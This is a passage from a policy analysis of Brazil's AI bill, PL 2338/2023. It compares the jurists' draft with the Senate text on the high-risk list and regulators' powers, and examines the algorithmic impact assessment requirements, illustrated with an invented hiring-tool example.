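The EU AI Act has a similar exception for narrow procedural tasks, but with two safeguards. A supplier that relies on it must document its reasons, and a system that profiles individuals always remains high-risk. The Senate's exception has neither safeguard, and the preliminary assessment in which a supplier might have recorded its reasons is now optional.

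### What the Senate changed

The table compares the jurists' entries with those in Gomes's version of 27 November 2024, about two weeks before the Senate vote.

| Purpose | Jurists' draft | Version of 27 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | All safety devices | Relevant risk to people and of interrupted essential services |
| Education | Whole field | Decisive role in admission or academic progress; monitoring of students, except purely for security |
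| Work | Includes allocation of tasks | Allocation of tasks removed |
| Credit rating | Yes | No |
| Health | Whole field | Diagnosis and procedures with a relevant risk |
| Autonomous vehicles | Any risk to physical integrity | Relevant risk, in public spaces |
| Courts | Whole field | Risk to individual liberties and the democratic rule of law; administrative support excluded |
| Biometrics | All identification systems | Emotion recognition only |
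| Borders | All migration management and border control | Decisions on entry to the country |
| Content recommendation | No | Large-scale systems designed to maximise engagement |

Most of these changes address the complaint about whole fields. The hospital's appointment calendar is no longer high-risk, while the program that marks tumours still is. The change to the entry on work is harder to justify, because the software that distributes delivery orders can determine how much each courier earns.

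The infrastructure entry seems to contain a mistake. Cardoso wanted to exclude systems that do not determine whether an essential service works, but Gomes's wording makes a system high-risk "provided that" it is not decisive for the service. Taken literally, this wording could cover software that merely assists an electricity grid but not software that controls it.

Gomes also revised the criteria for adding uses to the list. The new ones include harm to children, freedom of expression, the democratic process and cybersecurity. He removed the two criteria on personal data and the one on large scale, which he argued would impose a heavy burden because most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data. But the jurists meant the number of people a system affects, and a system trained on billions of documents may serve only a single office. Senator Mara Gabrilli had suggested a better solution,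 counting large scale only where there was also a risk of harm.

### The uses that disappeared

Content recommendation was removed from the high-risk list before the final vote. The committee approved its text after an agreement among the parties, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). That text excluded social network algorithms, as ANPR (2024), the association of federal prosecutors, noted. The list the Senate passed therefore has twelve entries. Article 77 also leaves content moderation to a separate law, so regulators could not restore it to the list.

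Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the entry restored. It cites studies of discrimination, poor performance in some languages and effects on behaviour, and argues that rules for an AI system differ from rules for a platform. The coalition switches between recommendation and moderation, though a feed that keeps teenagers scrolling does a different kind of harm from a filter that deletes posts. CGI.br concentrates on moderation and asks Congress to delete article 77. It concedes that regulators would have to avoid overlap with Brazil's internet law and any future law on platforms, and this need is the best argument for dealing with the subject separately.

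The case for restoring credit scoring to the list is stronger. CGI.br notes that credit bureaus such as Serasa and SPC Brasil score the whole population, and that these scores can affect mortgages, insurance and job applications. It cites a Serasa classification with groups such as "undisciplined consumers" and "excluded from the system". CGI.br's proposed entry covers credit analyses, scores and rankings in which AI is decisive.

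The omission also hurts borrowers more than it would have under the jurists' draft, which gives people a right to an explanation at every level of risk. In Gomes's version, only people affected by high-risk systems have the right to an explanation, to contest a result or to ask for human review. Brazil's data protection law fills part of the gap by letting people request a review of fully automated decisions about their credit profile, but it does not require the bureau to test its system for bias before using it.

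CGI.br also found that the Senate text contradicts itself. It prohibits AI that assesses people's traits or past behaviour to predict crime, yet its high-risk list still includes administrative investigations that predict offences from personal profiles. A supplier could read the high-risk entry as permission to use a prohibited system. CGI.br would delete the prediction of offences from that entry and keep the part about assessing evidence. The coalition wants to prohibit predicting crimes from personal profiles, arguing that such systems reinforce structural discrimination, especially racism.

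The coalition would also move emotion recognition to the prohibited list, at least in public and semi-open places, because facial expressions vary between people and cultures and don't reliably show what someone feels. It would still allow clinical use with informed consent and direct human supervision. CGI.br suggests adding deepfakes to the high-risk list, especially those that spread political disinformation.

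The digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil was less critical. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, it welcomed the committee's text of 5 December 2024 as still protective of fundamental rights, even though the text no longer listed social-media algorithms as high-risk.

### From one authority to many regulators

The jurists gave one authority power over the list, and it could apparently add uses but not remove them. Gomes's version divides this power between sector regulators and a central authority. The sector regulators decide which applications within the listed purposes are high-risk and which are not, and their view prevails on technical matters. The central authority issues general guidance and publishes the combined list. A company that disagrees with a high-risk classification may petition both, and must attach its preliminary assessment.

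This arrangement suits health, where a specialist regulator can tell a radiation program from a reading aid. It also lets a regulator shrink the list in practice, without a vote in Congress, by deciding that common applications in its sector are not high-risk. The law requires public participation and an impact analysis first, but a regulator close to its industry may still be lenient.

Recruitment software has no obvious regulator of its own. A separate government bill, 6.237/2025, would assign such cases to the National Data Protection Agency. CGI.br's proposed amendments already refer to a "residual regulator" with this role.

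## What must the algorithmic impact assessment contain?

The jurists' draft requires an algorithmic impact assessment when a preliminary assessment has found a system to be high-risk. In the memorandum included in Senado Federal's final report, the jurists explained that they gave the impact assessment its own section because it is prominent in American and European regulation. They also wanted the public to be able to examine and debate the risks. Pacheco's bill repeats the section (articles 22 to 26) almost word for word.

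### Who carries it out

Article 22 places the duty on both suppliers and operators. This makes sense because the company that builds a recruitment program knows how it trained the program, while the employer knows which jobs it is filling and who applies. But the article does not divide the work between them, so they could write separate assessments, share one, or each wait for the other to start. The duty also depends on the preliminary assessment, so it may not cover a general chatbot that an employer uses to screen CVs.

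Senator Laércio Oliveira, in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed placing the duty to carry out the assessment on suppliers or developers alone, and Jesus (2024) filed the same wording. That would avoid duplicate work, but it would miss harm caused by the employer's own choices, such as setting the pass mark too high.

Article 23 requires the assessors to have the relevant technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and "functional independence", which the draft does not define. This presumably allows a company to use its own employees, provided that the managers who want to sell the product cannot dictate the findings. The competent authority decides when someone from outside the supplier must conduct or audit the assessment. Read literally, that rule would allow the outsider to be an employee of the operator, who may have just as much interest in a favourable result.

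### What goes into it

Article 24 sets four stages: preparation, understanding the risk, mitigation and monitoring. It does not describe them, but it lists what the assessors must consider and record:

- the risks known or foreseeable when the supplier developed the system, and any others that one can reasonably expect
- the system's benefits
- the likelihood of harm, including the number of people it could affect
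- the severity of the harm, including the effort needed to mitigate it
- the logic by which the system works
- tests for effects on people's rights, especially discrimination, with their results and any corrections
- training and awareness measures about the risks
- mitigation measures and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after them, with a justification and frequent quality checks
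- measures to tell the public, especially likely users, about the residual risk

Two of these items combine measures that assessors should keep separate. The number of people affected measures the scale of a harm, not its likelihood, and a rare error in a national benefits system can still affect thousands. The effort needed for a correction is also a poor guide to severity, because a fatal dosage error may take a programmer only an afternoon to fix.

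If a system may cause harm that is irreversible or hard to reverse, the assessors must also consider evidence that is "incipient, incomplete or speculative". For example, if a few doctors suspect that a diagnostic program misses tumours in younger patients, its supplier cannot leave the suspicion out of the assessment merely because no study has confirmed it. The rule does not specify how much weight to give the suspicion, or require the supplier to withdraw the program.

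The assessment continues for as long as the system is in use, and the authority sets how often agents must update it. Each update must include a consultation with interested parties, which may be simplified. Oddly, the draft does not require a consultation for the first assessment, when changes are usually easiest to make, although the authority may demand one depending on the risk and the size of the organisation. Article 21 is stricter for public bodies, which must hold a public consultation and a hearing before they use any high-risk system.

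The authority receives the assessment, and the public receives its conclusions, except for trade and industrial secrets. Under article 26, the published conclusions must cover at least the system's purpose and context, the mitigation measures, the level of residual risk and any participation by affected groups. Article 43 requires the authority to put the public documents in an open database of high-risk systems. The minimum list does not include test results, so a company might publish a residual risk of "low" without the error rates behind it. The authority could require test results through its power to regulate what companies publish.

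The assessment draws on the other duties in article 20, and assessors would have little to examine without the tests and logs that the article requires. Agents must document how they built the system, log its operation automatically, test its accuracy and robustness, check their data for bias, and make its results explainable. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

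### A hiring tool in four stages

Suppose a retail chain wants a program to screen 10,000 applicants a year, half of them men and half women. All figures in this example are invented.

**Preparation.** The assessors describe the program's purpose, logic and data, and the people it will affect. The Brasília research centre LAPIN has published a method for this stage, *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais* (Lemos, Buarque and colleagues, 2023). It advises assessors also to check the system's legality and decide whether to involve outsiders, giving written reasons if they do not. Here the description already gives cause for concern, because the supplier trained the program on the chain's past hiring decisions. In 2018 Reuters reported that an Amazon screening tool trained in a similar way had favoured men and marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

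**Understanding the risk.** Experienced recruiters read the 10,000 CVs from an earlier year and judge 1,000 men and 1,000 women to be qualified. The program rejects 100 of these men and 250 of these women, so a qualified woman is two and a half times as likely to be rejected as a qualified man. Lemos and colleagues insist that assessors look at the risk from the affected person's side. This matters here because the chain may still fill all its vacancies and hardly notice the 350 qualified people it rejected.

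**Mitigation.** The supplier traces part of the gap to phrases that reveal an applicant's sex, removes them and retrains the program. It then repeats the test.

| Invented results | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men rejected, out of 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 120 (12%) |
| Qualified women rejected, out of 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 140 (14%) |
| All qualified applicants rejected, out of 2,000 | 350 | 260 |
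| Unqualified applicants accepted, out of 8,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

The correction helps women a great deal and slightly hurts men. It also gives the recruiters 290 more CVs to read. The assessors must record the remaining errors as residual risk and justify them. Lemos and colleagues would add a test of proportionality, which article 24 does not list. This test would ask whether the chain could get the same result by a less intrusive method, such as a short skills test.

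**Monitoring.** The chain never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so its ordinary records will not show these mistakes. It could have recruiters read a random tenth of the 7,260 rejected CVs each year. If nothing had changed, they would find about 12 qualified men and 14 qualified women, too few to show reliably whether the gap had moved by a few percentage points. A larger sample would cost more but measure the gap much more reliably. If the chain later used the program to hire warehouse staff, it would need to repeat the tests, because the first tests covered different jobs and probably different applicants.

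### Neither a licence nor a general duty to stop

The chain does not need anyone's approval to start using the program. Article 22 requires agents to send their assessments to the authority, but it sets no deadline for doing so and does not require them to wait for an answer. Lemos and colleagues recommend consulting a supervisory authority first if the residual risk is still high, but the draft contains no such step.

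The draft also sets no maximum level of residual risk. Under article 21, a public body must stop using a system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in the assessment. Private companies have no equivalent duty. If the correction had failed, a ministry would have had to drop the program, while the retail chain would only have had to record and justify the risk under article 24.

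The chain would still have had good reason to stop, because article 12's ban on discriminatory systems also binds companies and the authority could suspend the program. An assessment showing that the program rejected 25% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men would be strong evidence against the chain. But the prospect of creating such evidence also gives a company a reason to test less thoroughly or describe the results vaguely. It is also hard to see why the express duty to stop should depend on who the employer is.

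### Cost, secrets and independence

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that small firms may have neither the specialists for an assessment nor the money for consultants. They would keep the core of the assessment for every firm but adjust the effort to the firm's size and the technology's impact. Similarly, Article 32 of the jurists' draft lets the authority set different conditions and requirements for small firms and startups, but does not exempt them. Not exempting them seems right, since a three-person startup can sell a screening program to employers with thousands of applicants.

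Lemos and colleagues also argue that assessments can benefit companies. They cite Open Loop, a programme supported by Facebook AI, which tested assessments with at least ten companies and startups and found that all of them improved at identifying and reducing risks. Such a trial cannot show what a compulsory assessment would cost a small Brazilian firm.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, which the draft protects when assessments are published. Lemos and colleagues suggest publishing a summary that still lets readers understand the risks. The draft does not specify who decides what counts as secret. The retail chain could publish its error rates for men and women without revealing the program's code or training data, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the rates. Gabrilli wanted the health regulator to decide which assessment documents should go to the public and which only to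 health professionals and services. Restricting access might suit technical details, but patients have as much interest in the residual risk as their doctors.

Independence is harder to secure because the company being assessed pays the assessor. An employee may fear losing their job, and an outside consultant may want the next contract, so Article 23 helps only partly, even when the authority requires an outside assessor. Publication would help more if it included the test results, because researchers and applicants could then question them.

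### No settled method, and a second report

No method of conducting an algorithmic impact assessment is universally accepted. Lemos and colleagues built their eight-step method from a Dutch model, the Open Loop trial and guidance by the British data protection regulator. They match the steps to the jurists' four stages, but the match is weakest for monitoring, to which they assign documentation and publication. They give better advice on monitoring elsewhere, where they recommend repeating the assessment after any substantial change and also periodically, commonly every one or two years.

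They also concede that nobody has clearly defined an "acceptable" residual risk, so each assessor decides. They note that IBM stopped developing facial recognition because of its risks while other companies carried on. A common list of contents makes assessments easier to compare, though it cannot remove such disagreements. Without article 24, one supplier of hiring software could test for discrimination while its competitor did not.

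Brazil's data protection law already provides for a similar document, the data protection impact report. It describes processing of personal data that may endanger civil liberties and fundamental rights, along with the safeguards. The National Data Protection Authority can order an organisation to produce the report, and recommends that organisations prepare it before processing begins. The retail chain could therefore have to describe its applicants' data in both documents.

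Lemos and colleagues point out that the data protection report deals with risks from processing personal data, whereas the algorithmic assessment also covers the behaviour of the system itself. For example, software that controls a water network could cut off a city's water without using any personal data. It would be sensible to let organisations combine the two documents where they overlap. The jurists' draft does not provide for this, but article 27 of Gomes's version of 27 November 2024 does.

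### A shorter list in the Senate text

The Senate text keeps the assessment compulsory for high-risk systems but cuts most of the detail. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) quotes the new articles 25 and 26. They drop the four stages and require the assessment to cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the mitigation measures and how well those measures work. They no longer mention discrimination tests, the number of people affected or speculative evidence of irreversible harm.

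The new text improves on the jurists' draft by explicitly requiring the assessment before a system enters the market, which the draft only implied. It also requires an update at least whenever the system changes significantly, and lets each company ask others in the supply chain for the information it needs.

It is less clear who is responsible. The duty now falls on the developer or deployer "that introduces" the system or puts it into circulation on the market, according to its role. An employer that only uses a program it has bought might argue that it does neither. The same sentence refers to high-risk use as well as high-risk systems, which suggests that the Senate did not mean to exempt such employers. The Chamber should state explicitly that the duty applies to them.

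Sector regulators may relax the assessment in some cases. They share with the central authority the power to set its criteria and decide how often companies must update it. Data Privacy Brasil fears that companies will face different rules at different times, depending on how quickly their regulator acts. It also warns that a supplier acting in good faith could choose a method that a regulator later finds inadequate. It wants the central authority to issue general rules first. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, also stressed the need for clear regulation.

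Data Privacy Brasil proposes a minimum method that would restore the four stages and most of the jurists' list. The organization is wrong that the first version of the bill lacked an adequate method, since its own proposal copies much of article 24. The copy omits the severity of harm, apparently by accident. A second proposed article prescribes a "simplified" procedure without limiting it to simpler cases, so a company could not tell which procedure to follow.

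Data Privacy Brasil also wants sector regulators to decide when an outsider must conduct or audit the assessment. This would restore part of article 23, which required expertise and independence that the assessment section of Gomes's version does not. The Senate text lets the central authority audit high-risk systems or order audits. An audit by the authority would avoid relying on an assessor who depends on the company for work, but the authority is unlikely to have the staff to audit more than a few systems.

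The requirements for public participation have also become weaker. The jurists required participation in every update, while the Senate text lets the authorities decide when it is necessary. Gomes's version also drops the consultation and hearing that public bodies had to hold before using a high-risk system, though it keeps their duty to stop using the system if they cannot reduce the risks. Data Privacy Brasil would make participation compulsory unless the central authority simplified or waived it, and would let civil-society organisations represent the people affected. For a hiring tool, consulting these organisations is more practical than consulting 10,000 applicants one by one, and a women's organisation or trade union might well ask about error rates that the employer had not thought to check.
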